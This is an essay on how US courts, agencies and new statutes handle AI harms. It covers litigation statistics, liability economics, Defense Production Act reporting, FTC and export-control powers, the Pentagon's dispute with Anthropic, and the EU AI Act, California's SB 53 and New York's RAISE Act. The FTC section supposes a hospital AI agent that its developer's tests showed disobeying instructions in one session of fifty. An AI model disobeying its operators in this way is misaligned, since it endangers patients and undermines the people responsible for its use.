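*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, July 2026) examines which AI disputes reach the federal courts. Yu and Hutson searched the government's public repository for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages and found 727. One researcher discarded 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559 dating from 2006 to April 2026. They developed categories by reading batches of ten opinions, then had GPT-5 sort the rest. A hand check of 50 opinions showed close agreement.

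| Topic | Opinions | Who most often sued whom |
|---|---|---|
| AI used in the lawsuit itself | 217 | Not counted |
| Intellectual property | 135 | AI owners sued other AI owners (57) |
| Consumer protection | 86 | People affected by AI sued businesses that used it (48) or owned it (46) |
| Data protection | 43 | People affected by AI sued its owners (26) |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | People affected by AI sued its owners (15) |
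| Justice and equity | 22 | People affected by AI sued organizations that used it (14) |
| Anti-competition | 18 | AI owners sued users (9) |

The largest group has little to do with AI governance, since most of these opinions concern AI-generated documents that a party filed in a lawsuit about something else. Of the other 342 opinions, individuals were the plaintiffs in 150 and companies in 138, while companies were the defendants in 265. Even the 38 opinions on harmful conduct include disputes unrelated to safety, such as a company's complaint that others had used its AI service without paying.

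Yu and Hutson also looked for suits in each area where the law professor Ryan Calo had predicted that AI would challenge policymakers. They found none on safety and certification, meaning whether AI systems are safe enough and who certifies them. This is unsurprising, since a plaintiff needs a legal duty to enforce. No general federal law requires a developer to certify a model, and courts can't fill that gap by waiting for a better case.

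The study then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and failures. Unfair discrimination and unequal performance accounted for 147 incidents, nearly 15 percent, compared with 22 of the 559 opinions, or about 4 percent. Failures and limitations of AI systems accounted for 261 incidents, about 26 percent, and matched no single category of opinions. Intellectual property dominated the opinions but had almost no counterpart in the database.

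Yu and Hutson conclude that the outcome of a case depends more on which harms existing statutes recognize than on where AI has caused harm. Their evidence supports this only in part. The database sorts incidents by what went wrong, while courts sort cases by legal claim, so a crash caused by faulty software could count as a system failure in the database and as negligence in court. Lawsuits also reach judgment years after incidents. The study covers only federal opinions, so it omits Raine and the other suits in the San Francisco court, where much of the litigation over chatbot injuries is taking place. The figures show that certain kinds of harm rarely reach a federal opinion, but not how many injured people went without a remedy.

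### The argument for leaving the law alone

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, is much more optimistic about existing law. He begins by arguing that people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then restrict it, as they did with the printing press, comic books and elevators, and that much of the fear looks foolish in hindsight. But his examples leave out the fears that proved justified. Legislatures also acted against factory injuries, air pollution and junk faxes, and Arnold and Musser credit the pollution and telemarketing laws with significantly reducing the harms they targeted.

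His claim about doctrine is stronger. "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm," he writes, and courts can apply general duties to any technology. The Workday and Garcia rulings support him, since neither judge needed a new statute to let the case proceed. But both plaintiffs could point to someone who had already been injured. General law is much less effective against a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

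Dickinson also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central authority can gather enough local, changing information to write good detailed rules. This is a serious objection to a statute that specifies how engineers must build a model. It has less force against one that requires a developer to test the model and publish the results, because legislators would not need to predict them. Judges also lack information, since they learn only what the parties bring them, usually after the harm.

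He expects the largest companies to shape any AI statute to suit themselves, at the expense of smaller rivals. They may well do so, though a lobbied bill is at least public before it becomes law. The largest companies also have advantages in court, where they can choose which cases to settle and which to appeal, and over time the precedents tend to favor them.

His last premise is that agencies find updating rules so laborious that they stop trying, fall back on informal guidance and leave outdated rules in force. Courts are also slow to change. They disagreed about voiceprints for years and took decades to turn against bite marks. A legislature can also give a statute an expiry date, which a precedent doesn't have.

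Dickinson accuses supporters of regulation of comparing existing law with an ideal regulator, and he is right that real agencies can be biased and slow. But he must likewise defend real lawsuits, with their costs, delays and settlements, rather than the common law as it would work if every injured person could sue. He concedes that a new law is sometimes sensible, so the disagreement is mostly about how often. His case is much stronger for ordinary frauds and injuries than for a rare catastrophe.

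### Who can afford to sue

Arnold and Musser blame procedure more than doctrine for the weakness of existing law. Their best examples are laws that changed who could sue. In the 1970s Congress let private citizens sue polluters, because regulators could not catch them all. In 1991 it passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which lets people who receive illegal robocalls sue the callers for at least $500 a call.

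The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 now applies to AI-generated calls. The cases Yu and Hutson collected include a suit by the League of Women Voters over robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. They found that class actions, in which many people with similar claims sue together, most often relied on consumer protection statutes. The Act's fixed sum per violation helps plaintiffs because they don't have to prove how much each unwanted call cost them.

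Arnold and Musser also ask whether something like workers' compensation, which pays without a lawsuit or proof of fault, could help people with small claims against AI systems, such as applicants denied welfare benefits by faulty software.

Dickinson's side can use this argument to say that the substance of the law is sound, while supporters of legislation can answer that it was mostly legislatures that fixed the procedures. Some federal agencies have created class actions on their own authority, but a court can't award every robocall victim $500 unless a statute sets the sum.

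### When the harm is larger than the company

Better procedure does not help if the defendant can't pay. Suppose an AI model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year (0.001 × $1 trillion). A developer that expected to pay for all the damage would have good reason to spend up to $1 billion a year to eliminate the risk.

A developer worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, even if a court awards $1 trillion. Its expected loss is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year, which is 1 percent of the expected harm. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". A company worth $2 trillion could pay the whole award, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year.

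Both figures assume that the victims win. They would need experts to show that the model caused the damage, and the judge might exclude the experts because nobody had tested their methods on a comparable disaster. If exclusion ended half of the cases, each company's expected loss would halve.

| | Company worth $10 billion | Company worth $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society each year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
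| Expected liability if victims always win | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Expected liability if judges exclude the causation evidence half the time | $5 million | $500 million |

Escaping liability half the time can change what even the large company does. Suppose a safety program costs $300 million a year and cuts the risk in half, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. The program is worth having, and a large company that was certain to pay for the harm would adopt it to save $500 million in expected liability. If the company expected to escape half the time, it would save only $250 million and would lose money on the program. The small company would save at most $5 million and would not consider it.

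The 50 percent figure is invented, and no study has measured how often courts would exclude experts after an AI disaster. The calculation also ignores reputation and conscience, which may make a company more careful than the threat of a lawsuit alone would. It leaves out two things that would weaken that threat: some victims would never sue, and a large company could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes hold the parent company liable anyway, but a plaintiff can't count on it.

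### Repairs, and who could make them

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages, payments beyond compensation, for cases where an AI system causes limited harm but came close to causing far more. In the example, suppose the same careless conduct also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million accident. To make the developer face the full expected cost of $1 billion a year, a court would have to add about $10 billion to the award for the smaller accident, because 10 percent of $10 billion is $1 billion. That is everything the small company owns, but the company would face the whole cost of the risk before the catastrophe happened.

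Courts already award punitive damages, so state judges could go partway without a statute. But they usually require proof of recklessness or worse, and many states cap the amount by law. The U.S. Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and neither state judges nor state legislators can remove that limit. The award in the example would be a thousand times the compensation. If the near miss had injured nobody, there would be no award to increase, and only a statute could impose a penalty.

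Compulsory insurance also needs a statute, because a court can't order a developer to buy a policy before anyone has sued it. An insurer would examine the developer's safety practices before setting a price, and a careless company would pay more or find no coverage. The scholar Anat Lior has suggested private insurance as an alternative to some AI regulation, and Dickinson cites her work approvingly. But a policy covering the full $1 trillion would cost the small company at least $1 billion a year, a tenth of its value, and probably no group of insurers could promise that much. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and since 1957 it has required reactor operators to carry insurance but has limited their total liability, which leaves part of the risk with the public.

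Without new legislation, state courts could hold developers strictly liable for especially dangerous work, as they have done for blasting. Victims would then not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove causation, and the company would still run out of money. The European Union's new product liability directive eases the proof of causation in some cases. A similar rule would help victims whose experts are excluded, but it would not solve the problem of bankruptcy.

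### Other limits

Several other obstacles can end a suit before anybody examines the AI system.

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must have a concrete injury that is actual or imminent. A negligence claim generally requires harm that has already happened. Yu and Hutson conclude that near misses are therefore unlikely to reach court, although engineers often learn the most from them.

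**Arbitration.** Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision is usually confidential and sets no precedent. Courts don't always enforce these clauses. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to force ChatGPT users into arbitration in a suit against Microsoft, though he dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

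Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court used it to dismiss claims that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks, without deciding whether the algorithm had caused harm. Some judges now read the protection more narrowly. In November 2025, a California judge sent three suits over social media's effect on young people to trial despite a Section 230 defense (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). A chatbot's developer has a weaker argument than Facebook had because its own model writes the words, although users' prompts and other people's writing also shape the output. Only Congress can rewrite the statute to settle whether it protects chatbot developers.

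Conway left the free speech defense open, and it has come up again in the litigation over the Florida State shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. If courts accept the defense, a new statute could not easily get around it, because the First Amendment limits legislatures too.

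**Secret settlements.** The defendants in Garcia's case also settled four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, and ABC 17 News reports that the terms were not immediately available. Families may reasonably prefer payment and privacy to years of litigation. But other parents then don't learn what the company knew, and its competitors don't learn how much they might have to pay for similar carelessness.

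Money can't bring back Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine, and after a large enough disaster there might be no working court to order payment. A judge can sometimes act before the harm happens by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or to stop. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge quickly ordered the company to keep his account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order mainly kept things as they were. The woman also knew whom she feared and could describe the danger to a judge, whereas people at risk from an unreleased model usually don't know they are in danger.

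## What regulators can do with the powers they have

If Congress has given an agency the power, it can demand documents, attach conditions to a sale or order a company to fix a product before anyone gets hurt. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), published by the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, surveys statutes that might let the government track and license AI chips, the training of the most advanced models and their release. It ranks the Defense Production Act first, followed by export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal money and the FTC's consumer protection powers.

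They concluded that these powers did not add up to a full oversight system, and they thought a licensing program for a transformative technology should normally come from Congress. Their best working example was a reporting requirement that had been running for about six months when they wrote and lasted only another six.

### Reports on large training runs

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president collect information for national defense "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department had mostly used it to survey industries that supply the military.

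In October 2023 President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI developers. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The company had to describe the training and how it was protecting the work from theft, and say who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do dangerous things.

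About 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI chip at the time, can perform roughly 10^19 useful operations a second. At that rate they would take about 116 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the rule concerned only a handful of companies. The size of a training run is a crude guide to danger, but a company knows how much computing it plans to use before it starts training, when nobody can yet test the model.

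By late January 2024, Commerce was demanding reports. In September it proposed a formal regulation requiring them quarterly, but never finalized it. Critics objected that the Defense Production Act is meant to promote production, not restrict it. Bullock and colleagues found that argument legally dubious, but they thought the executive order was unusual because it required reports indefinitely in peacetime, whereas earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. Nobody sued, so no court ruled on the dispute.

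President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. He did not need a vote in Congress, and he did not have to publish a draft or answer comments. Like the forensic science commission, the reporting requirement lasted only as long as the executive branch wanted it. A reporting duty in a statute would have survived the change of president, though an administration could still have neglected to enforce it.

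The revocation left section 705 in place, so a later president could issue the same demand if Congress keeps renewing the Act. The 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

Other parts of the Act give the president broader powers on paper. He can make companies put government contracts first, as the government did with masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. He can also "allocate" materials, which in theory could let him give chips only to developers that meet safety conditions. Bullock and colleagues thought this unlikely, because no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War. Another provision protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Rival developers could use it to agree on safety standards, or even on a slower pace of training.

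In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that he might use the Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the safety limits on its use. Biden had used the same Act to get safety information from developers. The Act defines national defense broadly enough that both could at least argue it covered what they wanted to do.

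### Unfair or deceptive practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act covers almost any business. Its test for deception is much like the one in private consumer suits. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

In the invented hospital case, the developer's own tests had shown its agent disobeying instructions in one session out of fifty. If the developer had advertised the agent as reliable, the FTC would have a fairly simple deception case. If it had promised nothing, the FTC would have to argue unfairness. Patients could not have avoided the injury, because they didn't choose the software. But the developer would point to the hours the agent saves nurses, and the FTC would have to show that the harm was greater. Because "likely" injury is enough, the FTC could bring the case before a patient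 was hurt.

The FTC has used section 5 mostly against small companies that lied about AI. In August 2023 it sued Automators LLC, which had exaggerated what its AI tools could do for customers. The FTC has also made companies delete models built with illegally collected data, which would hurt a developer more than most fines. Under section 6(b) it can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested for harm to children.

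The FTC's reach over advanced models depends heavily on a theory that a company can break the law by giving others the means to deceive. Bullock and colleagues thought this theory could cover a developer whose model criminals foreseeably misuse. The FTC tried it in 2024 against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake customer reviews, and the company settled. In December 2025 the Commission, under new leadership, set aside the order. Settlements bind only the companies that sign them, and this one lasted about a year.

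The FTC also has limited penalties. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering customers' money in federal court. Bullock and colleagues note that consumer protection is an awkward tool against a model that helps somebody build a weapon. The FTC has no experience with that kind of danger, and the victims may never have been the developer's customers.

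Arnold and Musser suggest that the FTC may be repeating its approach to data security by publishing guidance for years before it brings a major case. That gives companies fair warning but delays enforcement by several generations of models.

### Medical software and cars

The FDA has the power that advocates of AI licensing want, but only over medical products. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, makers of most higher-risk devices need the agency's authorization before selling them. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. By 2025 the FDA had authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. For most of the authorized devices, the maker had to show only that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

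Whether software needs the FDA's permission depends on its intended use. A program sold to find tumors in scans needs it, but a general-purpose chatbot that gives an opinion on the same scan may not if its developer says it isn't meant for medical use. The agency could disregard a disclaimer that isn't credible, but it would have to make that case for each product.

Hadfield and Clark (2026) explain in *Regulatory Markets* why this is hard for any regulator of particular uses. The engineers who build a large language model can't anticipate, let alone test, everything people will do with it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, knows the difficulty from the developer's side.

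The FDA has also needed help from Congress to deal with software that keeps changing. Its approval system was designed for devices that stay the same after approval. A 2022 statute lets the agency approve a company's planned changes in advance, so the company doesn't have to apply again for each one. In 2016, Congress narrowed the agency's power by excluding some software that advises doctors from the definition of a device, provided that the doctor can check the reasons for the advice.

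Under a 1966 safety statute, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterward. If it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, it can order a recall, and the manufacturer must fix the cars for free.

NHTSA has used this old power on driving software without much difficulty. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. Tesla sent the fix over the internet. A few months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because cars were still crashing after the update. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which gives it data about failures that nobody sues over.

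No agency has a clear power to recall a general-purpose model. If a developer finds that its model helps people break into hospitals' computers, it may withdraw the model, but neither NHTSA nor the FDA can require it to.

### How a court would test an old statute

An agency could try to fill the gap by reading one of the broader statutes generously. Until 2024, *Chevron* (1984) would have helped somewhat, because it required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and if Congress has plainly left a decision to an agency, they check only that the agency stayed within the limits of its authority and reasoned properly.

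A second obstacle is the major questions doctrine. As Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Congress must be extremely explicit when it grants an agency a power of great economic and political importance. The FDA ran into an early version of this doctrine. In the 1990s it claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not meant the FDA to regulate tobacco, and Congress granted that power only in 2009. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court invoked the doctrine by name to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal.

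Suppose, then, that the FTC issued a rule under section 5. No developer may release a model that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking ability until an outside laboratory has examined it. A developer sues, and the judge would probably go through these questions:

1. **Did Congress let the FTC make this kind of rule?** The FTC can write rules against unfair practices, but a 1975 law requires it to show that the practice is widespread and to offer hearings. If only four companies have such a model, "widespread" is already an awkward word.
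2. **Is releasing an untested model an "unfair" practice?** After *Loper Bright* the judge reads the word without deferring to the FTC. The agency has a respectable argument, because a break-in can injure many people who could not have avoided it. The developer would answer that the statute covers injury to consumers, and that a criminal, not the developer, causes this one.
3. **Is it a major question?** The rule would control the release of products from some of the most valuable companies in the world, under words that Congress wrote long before computers were common. The developer would add that Congress has debated bills on exactly this subject and not passed them, which the Court counted against the FDA in the tobacco case. The FTC would most likely lose here.
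4. **Did the FTC reason properly?** If the rule got this far, the judge would check whether the agency had looked at the evidence, answered the main objections and explained why it chose this test and this score. Somebody would ask how often the test is wrong, which is the question judges neglected for decades with bite marks.

There would probably be a free speech claim as well, on the theory that a model or its output is a form of expression.

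The FTC would be much more likely to succeed if it claimed less authority. Congress has explicitly empowered it to issue a section 6(b) order requesting the same four companies' hacking tests, and to sue a developer that told customers its model was safe when its own tests showed otherwise. Neither action would stop a release by a company that complied with the order and described its model truthfully.

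The doctrine now limits presidents too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not let the president impose tariffs. Bullock and colleagues had placed some hope in this law because it lets the president regulate transactions with foreigners. It can still support sanctions and perhaps checks on foreign cloud customers, but a president who tried to use it to license models would have to explain why the justices should read it more broadly than they did for tariffs.

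### Renting the chips

The government has used export controls on AI more forcefully than any of its other existing powers. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or know-how abroad. BIS can move very fast. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter that immediately required a license for selling certain chips to China. When Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips to stay under the limits, BIS banned those too in October 2023, with only a few days' notice.

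The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has much less power over models than over chips. Software published for anyone to use is generally exempt from its controls, so a company can put a model's weights on the internet without a license. Removing that exemption would invite a First Amendment challenge, since courts in the 1990s struck down controls on publishing encryption software. Bullock and colleagues thought the case for controlling weights might be stronger, because nobody can read them. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS restricted the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026.

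The same November rule closed a gap in the controls on chips. BIS already required a license to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer's office was. The bureau reminded exporters of this requirement in May 2026, saying it was older than the abandoned Biden rule (BIS, 2026). But a company in Malaysia could buy the chips, put them in its own data center and rent them to a Chinese developer over the internet. This let Chinese companies use chips they were not allowed to buy (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*).

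In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Five months later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further than the bill without new legislation.

It did so by regulating the shipment of chips instead of their rental. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H200 chip rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 of them, a small fraction of a large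 data center. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one customer among several buildings. The rule also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

The rule's purpose is close to what Congress intended export controls to do, which is keep sensitive technology from a rival. It is harder to defend legally for chips that have already been delivered. Under the rule, a change of customer after export can require a license, even if the data center took no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days to get one. Morrison Foerster, whose clients include companies affected by such rules, calls several of the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. Export controls also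 don't obviously stop a Chinese company from renting a server in Virginia, because that server has never been exported.

Few companies will want to test any of this in court. Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on challenging agency rules, so much of the procedure that would hinder the FTC doesn't apply. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day BIS published it, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS (2026)), which suggests that the White House controls this power closely.

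That control makes policy quick to change in either direction. In January 2026 the same bureau had loosened the rules for selling chips such as the H200 to China. It now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers must meet conditions like those a safety regime might impose. An independent American laboratory has to check every shipment, and the applicant has to list remote users in China and several other countries.

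### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic tested two statutes that Congress wrote to keep sabotaged equipment out of government computers. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either use.

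On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. It refused, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded had no statutory basis. He then designated the company a supply-chain risk under both statutes. Each statute has its own route to court, so two sets of judges ruled on largely the same decision.

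| | Trial court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Defense procurement law, first enacted in 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage, not an open dispute over contract terms | Controlling or limiting how the product works, whatever the motive |
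| Free speech | Retaliation for criticizing the government | Exclusion for refusing a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Too late | Prompt enough, with a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Part of the split comes from the wording, since a law about adversaries is harder to apply to an American supplier than a law that covers anyone. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, also lists procedural failures. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but the official who wrote this one was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.

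The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) interpreted a broader law. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The majority held that neither word requires bad intent, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology industry association. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce its own contract. Many software licenses limit what the customer may do, so the limits of that reading are unclear.

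The courts' disagreement about the facts is harder to attribute to the statutory text. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped work for government users more than once, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. Lin found that the limits on the military's version were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not access the model once the department had it. She traced the refused requests to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version. She also asked why, if Hegseth feared sabotage, he had proposed days earlier to declare the company essential.

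Neither judge doubted that the Pentagon could have bought a different product. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked statute instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. Unlike ending the relationship, the designation stops other contractors from using Claude on the department's work.

This case differs from the imagined FTC rule because it involved national security. The D.C. Circuit read the statute's words for itself, as *Loper Bright* requires, but gave the department extra deference on the danger. When it refused in April to pause the designation, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a war, MeriTalk reports. An agency trying to stop an unsafe civilian release would get neither the extra deference nor the weight the court gave to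 military needs.

Bullock and colleagues suggested in their survey that the government could require safety practices in its AI contracts, since courts give presidents wide latitude over procurement. But in January 2026 Hegseth used contract terms for the opposite purpose, ordering that every AI contract allow any lawful use. The statutes give these powers to whoever holds office, without requiring that person to pursue safer AI.

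Both rulings remain open to further challenge. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear its case.

### Britain's existing regulators

In a March 2023 white paper, Britain made it official policy to rely on existing regulators, rejecting a new AI law and a new AI agency. The paper set out five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, for regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection), the Financial Conduct Authority and the medicines regulator to apply within their own fields. The principles had no legal force, so each regulator could act only as far as its own statute allowed.

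Existing powers have sometimes been enough. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office issued a preliminary notice against Snap, alleging that the company had not properly assessed the privacy risks of a chatbot it offered to millions of teenagers. Snap revised its assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. The case took less than a year and needed no new law, but it concerned personal data, the only aspect of the chatbot that this regulator could judge.

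No British regulator is responsible for advanced models as such. The government set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in late 2023 to test them. Unlike most regulators, it employs people who can do this testing, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay a release, so developers give it access voluntarily.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 said it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Its main proposal that fall was a scheme that would let companies test AI products while regulators relaxed some existing requirements.

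In January 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualized images of real people. It acted under the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that covers search services and content shared by users. Ofcom could investigate X because people were posting the images there, but the Act did not clearly cover the separate Grok app, where people could make the same images in private. In February the government said it would change the law to cover chatbots.

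## What AI statutes add and what they have delivered

While Britain's government was promising legislation, other legislatures passed AI statutes. A statute can supply six things that courts and older agencies can't easily supply:

- Safety duties before release. A judge needs a plaintiff first, and the FDA needs a medical product.
- Compulsory disclosure to an authority. The FTC can order companies to answer questions, but it has to know what to ask, and the Commerce Department's reporting demand for large training runs lasted about a year.
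- Incident reporting. Carmakers must report crashes involving automated driving, but American agencies had no similar power over general-purpose models.
- Protection for employees who report a danger. Most whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, and releasing a dangerous model may break no law.
- Licensing, under which a company must wait for permission.
- A permanent expert staff who can judge what developers tell them.

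None of the three main statutes on advanced AI has all six.

| | EU AI Act (most powerful general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before release | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks | Follow a published safety framework, publish a report at release | Same as California |
| Disclosure to an authority | The European Commission can demand documents and test the model | Regular summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | Same as California, plus registration |
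| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblowers | Covered by a general EU law | Covered, with an anonymous channel at large developers | No provision |
| License | No | No | No |
| Expert staff | AI Office | No new body | New state office |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
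| In force | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### Europe

Of the three statutes, only the EU AI Act could let officials stop a model. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. The 25,000 chips that would take 116 days to reach the American threshold would reach the European one in under 12.

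If a developer refuses to test such a model or hand over its results, the Commission can run its own tests and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined 3 percent, or $600 million, far more than either state could impose for one violation. The Commission got these enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began, and four months is too short to judge how it will use them. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

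Most large developers have signed a code of practice, published in July 2025, that they can use to show compliance. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the code, a developer has between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

The Act also regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices, whoever built the underlying model. The rules for these uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and its parliament agreed to delay the rules until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The same deal added a ban on AI tools that make sexualized images of real people without their consent, the problem that had exposed the gap in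 Britain's law.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill that leaves companies to decide what safety measures to take. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it.

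A violation therefore depends on what the company promised. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that its wording had been unclear. Only the state's attorney general can take such a dispute to court. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one, and the law on deceptive advertising has the same weakness as SB 53.

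The whistleblower section may prove more useful. It protects employees responsible for assessing safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken. They are the people most likely to know that their company is ignoring its framework.

### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited deployments that posed critical harm risks, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* in the AI law database AGORA. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought it imposed "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*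 reports that the changes also followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

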